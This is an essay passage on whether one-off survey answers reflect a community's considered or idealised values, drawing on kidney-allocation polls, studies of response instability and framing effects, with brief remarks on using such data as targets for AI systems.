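# Whether quick survey answers show a community's considered or idealised values

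## Three things a poll result might be taken to show

In an opinion poll, pollsters ask a sample of people the same question and count how many choose each answer. They have used these counts since the 1930s to describe what the public thinks, and some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use them to decide how a system should behave. People disagree about whether the counts are suitable for these purposes. Luskin, in *Deliberative Polling*, describes the sceptics' complaint that most citizens know little about politics, have thought little about it, and discuss it mainly with people who hold similar views.

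Suppose a town council telephones 100 residents, a fair cross-section of the town, and asks each whether heavy drinkers should rank lower than other patients for a donated kidney. Sixty say yes and forty say no.

The council can read the 60% in three ways. On the most modest reading, it shows only that sixty people answered yes to that wording on that day. A bolder reading treats it as a sign of what residents would say after learning about transplants and discussing them. The boldest treats it as a sign of what they would prefer if they had all the relevant facts and their judgments no longer contradicted one another. A council that wants to know what its town values usually wants one of the bolder readings, but it has only a tally of replies.

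Real respondents also give drinkers lower priority. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 online participants to choose between pairs of fictional kidney patients. Participants chose a 30-year-old with skin cancer in remission in 76.8% of that profile's comparisons when the patient had consumed one drink per month before diagnosis, and in 43.5% when the patient had consumed five per day. Texas A&M University's *Does Someone With Alcohol Use Disorder Deserve A New Liver?* (2025) describes a survey in which 4,177 American adults judged four liver transplant candidates and gave the least support to the one with alcohol use disorder.

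*Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting* (1999) provides some direct evidence that discussion changes answers of this kind. Researchers put 60 randomly chosen patients in North Yorkshire into ten small groups and gave them a questionnaire at the start of the first meeting and another at the end of the second. About half initially wanted lower priority for smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs, but after discussion many no longer did. The sample was small and came from one part of England, and the groups discussed health care in general rather than kidneys. Still, the researchers concluded that surveys without time for reflection "may be of doubtful value" to anyone who wants the public's considered opinions.

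*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) traces the boldest reading to Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice who appealed to what a better-informed public would say. Marshall argued in the 1970s that Americans supported the death penalty largely because they did not know the facts about it, and would find it unacceptable if they did.

### Four kinds of judgment

Helen, one of the residents, is cooking when the council rings, and she says yes to its survey question. Her yes is a *snap answer*, which is a reply that a person gives to a survey question once, immediately, and without new information, discussion or a chance to revise it. The tally is the same whether her yes comes from a conviction she has held for thirty years or from very little thought.

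Now the council invites Helen to a weekend of balanced briefing and small-group discussion. A deliberative poll, the method Luskin describes, surveys a random sample before and after an event like this. When surveyed on Sunday evening, she answers no. Her *considered opinion* is the view she actually reports after learning about the issue and weighing arguments for and against. The townspeople who stayed at home have no considered opinion in this sense, and the council can only infer from people like Helen what theirs would have been. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) makes the same point about deliberative polls in general, that the result describes a hypothetical public, better informed than the one that exists.

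*Reflective endorsement* is a person's approval of one of their own judgments after examining it, its grounds and its conflicts with their other judgments. Helen could do this alone, with no new facts. She might notice that she would never push a smoker down the list, because her brother smokes, and that she cannot say why drinkers are different. In that case she would not endorse her yes. But she might equally find that she still agrees with her snap answer, and so endorse it without any discussion. She might also fail to endorse a considered opinion. If she said no on Sunday because everyone at her table was saying no, she may disown that answer by Tuesday.

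Helen's *idealised preference* is the one she would have under specified better conditions, such as full information and consistency, whether or not she ever reaches them. It might be for a policy that nobody asked her about, such as giving lower priority only to patients who have refused treatment for their drinking. She might not arrive at it even after a weekend of discussion. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that even on hospital ethics committees, which exist to discuss such cases, members rarely have time to go through all the information, listen to some colleagues more than others, and are at risk of groupthink. Even with unlimited time for discussion, two theorists could credit Helen with different idealised preferences, because the definition leaves the "better conditions" open and they may specify them differently.

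### Values, beliefs and policy opinions

Helen's values may not have changed when her answer went from yes to no. "Heavy drinkers should rank lower" is a policy opinion, and people base policy opinions on both values and factual beliefs. Suppose Helen holds two values, that nobody should be punished for being ill and that kidneys should go where they will last longest. If she also believes that drinkers' transplants fail more often, she says yes without wanting to punish anyone. If a doctor then persuades her that a drinker's new kidney lasts as long as anyone else's, she says no, though she still holds both values.

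Another resident, Martin, says yes because he thinks people who damage their own health have a weaker claim to a scarce organ. The doctor's figures don't change his mind. His answer and Helen's are recorded identically in the council's tally. If 35 of the 60 yes votes come from people who reason as she does and 25 from people who reason as he does, a convincing lecture on transplant survival could cut the yes vote from 60% to 25% without changing any resident's values.

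Both sorts of people turn up in interviews. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) talked to 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Some treated a patient's past drinking as a clue to how the patient would do after the transplant. Others wanted to hold the patient accountable for it, especially if the patient had been given fair warning. In *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, which draws on German focus groups, one participant complained about patients who need an organ through negligence, while another thought it justifiable to pass over alcoholics and smokers because their prognosis is worse.

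Experimenters have tried to separate these grounds by varying the facts. Ubel, Jepson and colleagues (2001), in *Allocation of transplantable organs*, asked prospective jurors to divide 100 organs between two groups of 100 patients, one of which had a history of drinking or smoking that worsened its prospects. The jurors gave that group 33% of the organs. They gave significantly less to patients whose behaviour had caused the organ failure, which resembles Martin's reasoning. *Social Acceptability, Personal Responsibility, and Prognosis in Public Judgments and Transplant Allocation* (1999) reports a similar task, with hearts, given to 283 prospective jurors in Philadelphia. Prognosis affected their choices, but whether the behaviour had caused the illness did not. The jurors were also less willing to give hearts to people who injected drugs than to smokers or people who ate fatty food against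 medical advice, even when the drug users had the better transplant outcomes. The researchers concluded that many people regard such patients as less worthy. Better survival statistics would not change that attitude. The two experiments used different organs and different behaviours, so neither shows how much of the town's 60% comes from blame, from prognosis or from disapproval alone.

We can also sort answers too finely. *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility* distinguishes four grounds on which a health service might give lower priority to patients who share responsibility for their illness: a penalty for past conduct, solidarity or cost to others, breach of contract, and prognosis. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that any of the doctors they surveyed had such distinctions in mind. If doctors did not, Helen at her stove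 probably did not either, and some snap answers may have no settled reason behind them.

Researchers have tested Helen's factual belief. *The association between recipient alcohol dependency and long-term graft and recipient survival* (Gueye, Chelamcharla and colleagues, 2007) examined the records of 60,523 American kidney recipients, of whom 425 had a history of alcohol dependency. Dependency was associated with a hazard ratio of 1.38 for transplant failure (about 1.4 times the failure rate of other recipients at any given time) and 1.56 for death. *Pretransplant and Posttransplant Alcohol Consumption and Outcomes in Kidney Transplantation* (Jung, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) followed 907 Korean recipients and found no significant difference between drinkers and non-drinkers. However, only 83 of the Korean patients drank heavily. Their estimated ratio was 1.37, almost identical to the American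 figure of 1.38, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 3.69, so the sample was too small to settle the matter for heavy drinkers.

So the doctor who told Helen that drinkers' kidneys last just as long went beyond the evidence. A resident who knew all this would probably think that alcohol dependency is associated with somewhat worse results, and that "heavy drinker" in the council's question is too vague to show which patients it covers. Helen might go back to "yes", or to "it depends how much worse".

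Martin also relies on facts, though different ones. He assumes that drinking caused the kidney disease, but Gueye and colleagues call alcohol's causal role there controversial. He also assumes that the patient could have done otherwise. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* gives knowledge of the risk and control over the behaviour as the usual conditions for holding a patient responsible. Addiction makes control doubtful. If Martin learned more about addiction, he could therefore keep his principle that the culpable have a weaker claim but find that it applies to fewer drinkers than he had supposed.

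### Measuring a view and giving it authority

The council, however, has to act for the whole town. A community is a population whose members disagree, and the 60% describes how their answers are spread, not a view that any one resident holds. Thinking harder does not necessarily bring them to agree. Keswani and colleagues had their 20 interviewees talk through their reasons on two fixed pairs of kidney patients, and the interviewees still split 14 to 6 on one pair and 12 to 8 on the other. The team deliberately used hard cases, taken from the research behind *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), in which many participants had changed their choice when they met the same pair again. People's habits can also divide them. In the 2001 experiment with jurors, those who had never smoked discriminated most against patients with unhealthy histories, and current smokers discriminated least.

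Full information and consistency might not end the disagreement either, since Martin and Helen could each know every relevant fact and judge consistently, yet still weigh blame differently. Revel and Pénigaud go further and argue that a collective will is indeterminate. In their view, some representations of it are more reasonable than others, but no collective will exists apart from a procedure for producing one. "The town's considered view" is then shorthand for a spread of considered opinions plus a rule for combining them.

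The poll raises two separate questions. The *measurement question* is whether the poll tracks residents' considered view, meaning that the 60% is close to what the council would find after they had learned about the issue and debated it. The *authority question* is which view should guide decisions made in the community's name. Evidence can do much to answer the measurement question, but it cannot answer the authority question alone. A referendum may bind a town even if half the voters never opened the leaflet, and a town that deliberated for a month and again came out 60 to 40 against drinkers might still be wrong to act on that view.

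*Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (Bunnik, 2023) takes this last position. Bunnik reads studies as consistently showing that the public wants "own fault" to count in allocation, but thinks policymakers should refuse. The paper argues that addiction is a treatable chronic illness with causes largely beyond the patient's control, and that excluding patients because of it is incompatible with the equal moral worth of persons. Part of this argument is factual, and residents who learned the facts might come to agree. Only the appeal to equal worth overrules their views. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give more weight to the public. They argue that its moral concerns can differ from those of experts and still be valid, and that because it pays for public hospitals, it has some right to see its values represented there. Simon Haeder, who worked on the Texas A&M survey, suggests that bringing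 allocation closer to public opinion might persuade more people to become donors.

A person's considered opinion can include the view that someone else should decide. After their discussions, the patients in North Yorkshire were more reticent about the part their own views should play in setting priorities, and more sympathetic to the managers who set them.

The authority question also arises when an AI system makes the decision. An *alignment target* is whatever developers want the system's behaviour to match, such as instructions, preferences, survey answers or principles. A developer who scores a model by how closely its spread of answers matches the town's 60–40 split has made snap answers the target.

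Freedman and colleagues built a small early example. They converted their participants' choices into numerical weights, which a kidney-matching algorithm used to break ties between plans with the same number of transplants. In simulations, the weights significantly raised or lowered the chances of a match for patients in pairs whose blood types were in low demand. The team offered this as a proof of concept and wanted doctors, policymakers and others to take part before any real use. Sinnott-Armstrong, a member of the team, and Skorburg later proposed aiming instead for the judgments people would make if they were informed, rational and impartial. Using those judgments rather than participants' actual choices could change whether a heavy drinker in a pair with low-demand blood types gets a kidney.

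## What a one-off survey answer records

If the council rang the same 100 residents a month later with the same question, many would probably answer differently. In 1980 an American election survey interviewed the same people in January and again in June. Only about half gave the same answer both times on relations with Russia, and the result was similar for government services. About 30% would have matched by chance. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes these cases as fairly typical. *Response instability* is how often people change their answers when asked the same question again. Political scientists have argued about its causes since the 1960s, and each explanation implies a different view of what Helen's "yes" records.

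### Two towns with the same poll

Suppose two towns have 100 residents each. In town A, 60 residents always say yes and 40 always say no. In town B, every resident is ambivalent and says yes with probability 0.6 on any given day. A poll of everyone in town A gives 60–40, and a poll of everyone in town B will usually land within five points of that. A council with one such result therefore could not tell whether its residents disagree with one another or are each ambivalent.

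Asking everyone a second time separates the two. Let p be the probability that a particular resident says yes on any one occasion, and assume that the resident's two answers are independent of each other. The resident can switch by saying yes and then no, which has probability p(1 − p), or by saying no and then yes, which has the same probability. The chance of a switch is therefore 2p(1 − p). Averaged over all the residents, this gives

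expected switch rate = 2E[p(1 − p)],

where E stands for the average over the town. In town A every p is either 1 or 0, so the product is always zero and nobody switches. In town B the rate is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so 48% of residents switch.

A single poll can't detect this difference because it estimates only the average of p, which is 0.6 in both towns. The switch rate also depends on how much p varies between residents. If m is the average of p and Var(p) is its variance across residents, the formula becomes 2m(1 − m) − 2Var(p). Town B has no variance, so it has the highest switch rate possible for a 60–40 town. Town A has the most variance possible, 0.24, so its switch rate is zero, and real towns fall somewhere between the two.

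The independence assumption can fail. Residents who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, and then the switch rate understates how ambivalent they are. A news story about a transplant might also change some minds between the two calls, and those switches would not be wavering. Zaller and Feldman point out that researchers cannot separate lasting change from random fluctuation with only two interviews. Lasting changes should accumulate, making answers less alike as the gap between interviews widens, and checking for this takes at least three interviews. According to Zaller and Feldman, surveys with three or five rounds suggest that almost all instability in people's answers is random.

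### No attitude, or a badly measured one

Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), took unstable answers as a sign that many respondents had no real attitude to report. He used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, when ten in twenty would have done so by chance. Converse rejected the possibility that less informed citizens had views that made sense to them but combined in unusual ways, because such views should at least have stayed the same from one interview to the next. In a passage that Zaller and Feldman quote, he concluded that large portions of an electorate "simply do not have meaningful beliefs", even on issues that politicians have fought over for years.

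People's party loyalty was far more stable than their opinion on any policy. Among the policy questions, their answers were most stable on school desegregation and least stable on whether government or private business should handle things like housing. Converse suspected that many respondents thought about the housing question only when an interviewer raised it. Whether heavy drinkers should get kidneys is probably a question of this kind for most people in the council's town.

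In its strongest form, the non-attitudes account divides the public into people with fixed attitudes, who never change their answers, and people without attitudes, who answer at random. If 65% of respondents gave the same answer twice, only 30% would have an attitude. The other 70% would be guessing, and half of them would match their earlier answer by chance. Zaller and Feldman call this an extreme claim that Converse intended only for highly abstract issues. His later work with Gregory Markus treats attitudes as more or less "crystallized", but Zaller and Feldman complain that nobody has explained how to measure crystallization except by how stable the answers are.

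Achen (1975) attributed the inconsistency to the questions instead. In his model, respondents have attitudes, but survey questions and answer categories are vague, so the same attitude can produce different answers on different days. His estimate of this measurement error accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in the main earlier study. The same objection could apply to the council's question. "Heavy drinkers" might make Helen think in May of a man who drinks a bottle of whisky a day, and in June of her uncle, who likes his beer.

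Researchers cannot always tell the two explanations apart by interviewing people a second time. Suppose that in one town 42% of residents always say yes, 22% always say no and 36% toss a coin. In a second town, everyone has a fixed view and 62.5% favour yes, but the question is so vague that each resident gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Both towns poll at 60–40, and in both 18% of residents switch when the council asks again. After ten interviews, about 64% of residents in the first town have never changed their answer, compared with about 35% in the second. The towns also differ in how many of the residents who have a view favour yes, at about 66% in the first and 62.5% in the second.

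If unstable answers come from having no attitude, they should be concentrated among people who pay little attention to politics. The first studies to check did not find this pattern, which favoured Achen. Zaller and Feldman report that later studies, which used tests of political knowledge to measure attention, found that better-informed people answered more consistently. That counts against blaming the questions alone, since informed and uninformed people heard the same wording.

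If Achen is right, a simple remedy is to average a person's answers to many questions on one broad issue. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder argued in 2008 that this removes much of the measurement error and reveals well-structured, stable preferences. Suppose that 40% of the variation in answers to one question reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise. If ten equally good questions have independent errors, the share of variation in their average that reflects real differences is (10 × 0.4) / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 87%.

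The council could therefore ask ten questions about lifestyle and organ allocation instead of one, and average the answers. This would measure much better whether Martin, for example, generally thinks patients should bear the consequences of their own conduct. But it would not necessarily show whether he wants heavy drinkers to rank lower for kidneys, because a general leaning does not settle every particular case. Averaging also does not remove errors that all ten questions share. If they all use the word "drinker" and Martin always pictures someone violent, that picture will affect his average too.

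### Answering from whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman accept neither explanation. Measurement error typically makes up half or more of the variation in answers to an attitude question, and they object that the term names this variation without explaining it. They also doubt that unstable respondents have nothing in mind. They cite Jennifer Hochschild's long interviews with 28 Americans about equality, in which one man could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He had plenty of opinions, but they conflicted. He thought most rich people undeserving, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats".

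Their own model starts from *considerations*, meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue rather than the other. It has three axioms:

- **Ambivalence:** most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
- **Response:** people answer a survey question by averaging across the considerations that are salient to them at that moment.
- **Accessibility:** which considerations come to mind is partly random, but people are somewhat more likely to recall those they have thought about recently.

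Helen's two values can conflict. She says yes if she thinks first of making kidneys last, and no if she thinks first of not punishing people for being ill. Either answer reflects a value she holds rather than a guess. A person who has four considerations in favour for every one against, and who answers from a single consideration each time, will say yes in 80% of interviews and no in the rest. The answers fluctuate around a stable tendency. Achen's side had found this same pattern and interpreted it as a fixed attitude plus error. The axioms also imply that wording and question order will shift answers by bringing different considerations to mind.

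Answers alone cannot show whether a person has a fixed attitude, reported with some noise, or a mixture of considerations, so the two researchers asked people what they were thinking. They used a 1987 pilot study for the American National Election Studies, with interviews of 457 people in May and 360 in June about guaranteed jobs, government services and aid to Black Americans. Half of the respondents answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The others were asked to "stop and think" and tell the interviewer what each side of the question brought to mind before they answered it.

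In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, an early report on the data, Zaller and Feldman (1987) found that about 40% of respondents gave conflicting reasons within a single interview, but about two-thirds did so across their May and June interviews. Many people who seemed to be of one mind in a single interview therefore gave conflicting reasons over the two months.

People whose reasons conflicted across the two interviews were also more likely to change their answers. Among respondents who explained their answers afterwards, those whose remarks all pointed the same way in both interviews repeated their answer 87–96% of the time, depending on the issue. Those with evenly balanced remarks did so 50–59% of the time, though there were only 7 to 11 such people per issue. Conflict within one interview hardly predicted switching. One teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview.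 In May the teacher emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education, and in June wanted spending cut because government was too big, without mentioning schools.

This evidence has weaknesses. When two coders classified the same case, they disagreed 10–15% of the time. People who explain an answer they have just given may also be justifying it rather than recalling how they reached it. Zaller and Feldman say that the match between people's thoughts and their answers does not prove that the thoughts came first. Another objection is that people often form a judgment as information arrives and later report it from memory, instead of working out an answer on the spot. Psychologists had evidence of this for judgments of people, but Zaller and Feldman knew of none for policy issues, which they thought were too numerous and obscure for most citizens to keep track of.

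Under this model, the council cannot tell from one poll how residents would answer if they thought for longer. Suppose every resident of town B has considerations in a 60–40 mix in favour of yes, and answers from the first one that comes to mind. The poll reads 60–40. Now let each resident draw seven considerations at random and go with the majority. The chance that at least four of the seven favour yes is about 71%, so the expected result becomes 71–29, even though nobody has learned a new fact or changed their reasons. In town A, the same exercise would not change the result.

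The arithmetic depends on people who think for longer drawing a fair sample of their own reasons, and the pilot study gives some reason to doubt that they do. Zaller and Feldman expected the stop-and-think respondents to give more reliable answers, and on one test the politically informed ones did, in that their answers were more closely tied to their general ideology. But their answers were no more stable between the May and June interviews, and those of less informed respondents seem to have been less stable. On guaranteed jobs, for example, the correlation between the two interviews was 0.68 among less informed people who answered in the usual way and 0.45 among those who had to think first.

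Part of this may come from a difference between the questionnaires. Only the usual version let people say they had no interest in the issue, and 38% of the less informed gave no opinion in that version, compared with 4% in the other. Those who did answer the usual version were therefore a more opinionated group. But psychologists led by Timothy Wilson had also found that asking people to explain their attitudes can make their answers less reliable. They argued that people then recall reasons they can put into words and neglect their feelings. Extra thought alone may not bring a person closer to a considered opinion.

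Zaller and Feldman still thought polls meaningful. If 55% of Americans approve of the president, they wrote, then 55% are "on balance positive", although the people who make up that 55% will change from one survey to the next. This inference can fail, as it does in Town B, where every resident has more reasons for yes than for no. All of them are on balance positive, but the poll reads 60%, which is the average strength of the case for yes in residents' minds. In the later *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller maintains that the central model of his wider theory is sound but says that he understated the force of opinions that citizens may be unable to articulate when a survey prompts them.

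### Answering in order to do something

So far Helen has been trying to tell the council what she thinks, with varying success. *How We Do Things with Surveys*, a 2025 draft paper, treats a survey as a lopsided conversation in which respondents also use their answers to do other things. It borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of *speech acts*, which describes how people use words to promise, greet or insult as well as to state facts. The theory distinguishes the words (or, in a survey, the mouse click) from what the speaker means to do with them and from their effect. Helen's "yes" might be a judgment about kidneys, a way of condemning drunkenness, or a way of getting off the phone. In each case, the effect is that the council adds one to its tally.

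The paper collects examples from earlier research. After Republican leaders criticised postal voting in 2020, some Republicans said in a survey that they had voted in person, though official records showed they had voted by post. People who falsely claim to have voted tend to resemble actual voters, for instance in being more likely to be graduates. When researchers asked about a policy proposal so obscure that few if any respondents could have known of it, a fair number used their answer to express a view on the broader issue they thought it was about. This last case matters for Converse's argument because those respondents had no attitude to the proposal itself but weren't answering at random.

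Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to Understanding Survey Response*, likewise argue that sincerity is only one of the motives behind survey answers, and that partisan identity is the most famous of the others. It is uncertain how far this applies to questions about kidney transplants. The speech-act paper reinterprets existing findings rather than testing a new prediction, and it grants that reporting what one thinks is almost certainly the most important thing respondents do. Its strongest cases involve party loyalty or the duty to vote, whereas no party has a position on heavy drinkers and transplants. Still, drinking attracts moral disapproval, and a resident may say yes to express it without wanting any doctor to act on it.

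The paper suggests inviting different acts by asking separately what people personally believe, what position they would defend in public, what people like them think, how they would vote, and what policy the country should adopt. If Helen's answers differed, the council would know that its original question had left her to choose which of these to answer. Repeating the original question would not reveal this, because someone who always uses it to condemn drunkenness will give the same answer every time.

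### The same kidney patients, again and again

Most surveys of moral preferences, including those that developers use to build AI systems, ask each question only once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, the source of the hard cases in Keswani's interviews, tested whether people give the same answer when asked again. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up in every session. The researchers made these pairs harder to recognise by shuffling the order of the patients' features and swapping the patients from left to right. They ran two studies and analysed only participants who gave at least 300 answers, 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

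For each repeated pair, the researchers identified which patient a participant chose more often and counted how often the participant chose the other. People almost never did so on easy pairs. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports an average of around 10–18% on controversial pairs, and the averages listed for the four pairs that really divided participants range from 10% to 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

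These percentages are departure rates, which measure how often a person departs from their usual choice, rather than switch rates, which measure how often their answers on two randomly chosen occasions differ. A departure rate cannot exceed 50%, because a person's usual choice is by definition the one they make at least half the time. In town B, where everyone usually says yes, the departure rate is 40% and the switch rate is 48%. If the answers are independent, a participant with a departure rate of 14% would have a switch rate of 24%.

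The published figures allow a rough estimate of whether these participants resembled town A or town B. On the most evenly split pair, their pooled choices divided 53–47. The average departure rate was 13.6%, with a standard deviation of 14.4 percentage points between participants. If answers were independent, that implies a switch rate of about 20%, compared with about 50% if every participant had been equally torn. So the split on this pair came more from disagreement between people than from individuals wavering, though there was a good deal of both.

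Carelessness does not seem to explain why participants changed their answers. On one controversial pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they repeated it. They also went against it more often when the two patients scored almost equally on the weights inferred from their other choices. These look like close calls, although the study shows only that closeness and instability are correlated.

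The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each participant's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person gave the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. The figure was 88.6% for an imaginary participant who always followed one fixed rule, so some of the disagreement comes from fitting models to only 60 choices. The rest suggests that people weighed the patients' features somewhat differently from one session to the next.

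Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, analysing 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Sessions again had 60 choices and six repeated pairs, each shown twice per session. Average departure rates ran from about 6% to 20%, and were lowest on pairs where seven of the eight listed features favoured the same patient. They were higher where the features pointed in different directions. As in the earlier study, people who took longer tended to be less stable, though the association was modest.

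The participants' fitted models also drifted, and tended to be less similar the longer the gap between two sessions, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Others kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one, and models trained on these people's choices predicted their later choices less well.

Keswani and colleagues ask which of these changes an AI system ought to follow. People who narrow their attention to one or two features may be working out what matters to them, in which case their later choices are the better guide. Or they may be tired after a few hundred kidney decisions, in which case their earlier choices are better. The record of choices looks the same in both cases. Most of the 1,410 people who took part did not complete three valid sessions, so those who did were unusually persistent.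 People who gave up might have been less stable, so the true rate of instability among the public could be higher.

Interviews reveal some of what the choice records leave out. In the earlier kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 4 of the 20 participants changed their minds about which features mattered while explaining their reasons, and 6 expressed uncertainty about their judgments. One first said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then found it relevant as a clue to quality of life. Others wanted more information before deciding. The researchers note that people who lack information may fill the gap with different assumptions at different times. Their answers could therefore change even if their values stayed the same.

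### What a changed answer can show

If Helen says yes in May and no in June, the council has learned that either answer alone is a poor guide to what she will say in July, but it can't conclude that she lacks a considered view. She may be one of Converse's coin-tossers, answering at random. She may have steady values and have pictured a different drinker each time. She may be partway through making up her mind, so that her June answer is a better guide than her May one. Or she may think that the drinker and the other patient have equal claims, in which case she can pick either without contradicting herself. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* raises this last possibility and adds that the patients themselves will care about the outcome. Someone who thinks the claims are equal might want a lottery, but she can't ask for one if the question offers only a choice between the two patients.

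Consistent answers are just as hard to interpret. If Helen said yes every time because of the same mistaken belief about transplants, her answers would be stable but still snap answers. Repeating a question can correct for mood, chance and lapses of attention, but it cannot give respondents facts or arguments they have never encountered.

Unstable snap answers also cannot show that Helen would fail to form a considered opinion if she had the chance. To find out, the council would have to inform her, let her hear the arguments on both sides, and then ask her more than once. If she knew the facts and did not think the patients' claims were equal, but still wavered between yes and no, the council would have some evidence that she had no settled view for its poll to record.

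## Answers that depend on how the question is worded

Helen might tell the council yes in one call and no in another on the same afternoon if the interviewer changed the wording. A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by wording or presentation when the facts described stay the same. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, complained that researchers still did not agree on what the term covered. Much of the confusion comes from using it for two different things.

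A strict framing effect involves two logically equivalent descriptions, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. For example, "Should heavy drinkers rank below other patients?" and "Should other patients rank above heavy drinkers?" are equivalent, so nobody can consistently answer yes to one and no to the other.

A loose framing effect occurs when different descriptions make different considerations prominent. Druckman and Nelson, in *Framing and Deliberation*, give the example of a speaker who describes a hate group's rally in terms of free speech, leading listeners to judge it on that basis. The council would be using loose framing if it asked some residents about "people who damaged their health by drinking" and others about "people with an alcohol addiction". A resident who would answer the two questions differently might be inconsistent, or might just be thinking about blame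 in one case and illness in the other.

### A disease, a speech and a budget

The best-known strict effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme, though in both versions it meant that 200 people would live and 400 would die.

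Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their theory of how people evaluate risky options. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost affects them less than the one before. Suppose, for simplicity, that the felt value of x lives is the square root of x, positive for lives saved and negative for lives lost. Saving 200 for certain is worth √200, or about 14.1, while the gamble is worth (1/3) × √600, or about 8.2, so the certain programme looks better. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the certain programme is worth −√400, or −20, and the gamble is worth −(2/3) × √600, or about −16.3, so the gamble looks better. The same rule produces both choices because the wording changes the reference point from everybody dying to nobody dying.

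An older experiment compared the words "forbid" and "allow". According to CBS News, Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 75% of Americans would "not allow" speeches against democracy, but only 54% would "forbid" them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the comparison in the 1970s and found a gap in the same direction. The gap has since appeared in 36 replications across ten countries, according to *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022). Researchers usually class this as a strict effect because they take not allowing a speech to mean forbidding it. But the two wordings are less exactly equivalent than those in the disease problem. For example, a town hall that declines to lend a speaker its stage has not allowed the speech there, but it has not forbidden it either.

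Americans' answers about welfare change when the question uses a similar phrase that is not equivalent. AP-NORC (2020), a research centre run by the Associated Press and the survey organisation NORC, reports that 62% say the country spends too little on "assistance to the poor", while 19% say it spends too little on "welfare". Assistance to the poor might include housing or school meals, and "welfare" may remind people of waste or of recipients they think undeserving, like the "welfare cheats" who angered one of Hochschild's interviewees. Someone who wants more public housing and smaller cash benefits can give both answers without contradicting herself.

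Since the mid-1980s, the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, has put each of the two wordings to a random half of its sample. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, found that the gap averaged 43.7 percentage points over 15 surveys and never fell below 38. Other wording changes in the same experiments made almost no difference. Asking about "national defense" instead of "the military, armaments, and defense" moved the answers by less than a point.

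Even the word "welfare" does not always change people's answers. YouGov replaced "government welfare" with "government assistance" in a set of questions and found no significant difference. The questions were about the people who receive help and how well the programmes work, not about spending, and neither version named the poor. The council therefore can't tell which words will change its poll results just by looking for loaded ones.

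### The argument from invariance

Some people conclude from such results that survey answers do not report values at all. Their argument has two premises:

1. If an answer reports what a person values, a change in irrelevant wording should not alter it.
2. Changes in irrelevant wording do alter people's answers.

Therefore, the argument goes, neither answer reports what the person values.

Tversky and Kahneman defend something close to the first premise with an analogy. If two mountains seem to swap heights as a traveller moves, at least one impression must be wrong, because the mountains have not changed. They add that people would want their own preferences not to depend on how a choice is framed.

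But this conclusion is too strong, because contradictory answers show only that at least one is mistaken. A bathroom scale that reads 70 kilograms on tiles and 64 on carpet is wrong at least once, but it may be right on the tiles. Concluding that neither answer is a report requires a further premise, that an answer counts as a report only if the person would have given it under either wording. This standard is reasonable for the council, which has no way of knowing which of its wordings produces accurate answers.

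In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) use framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without support from any inference. They argue that if equivalent descriptions produce contradictory judgments often enough, the process behind the judgments is unreliable and people should check its results by reasoning. They do not draw the stronger conclusion that people have no justified moral judgments.

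### Whether the wording was irrelevant

The second premise assumes that the two wordings do not differ in any way that matters. David Mandel disputed this for the disease problem in 2014. People might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On this reading, the certain programme is better in the first description and worse in the second, so a careful person could change her choice without being inconsistent.

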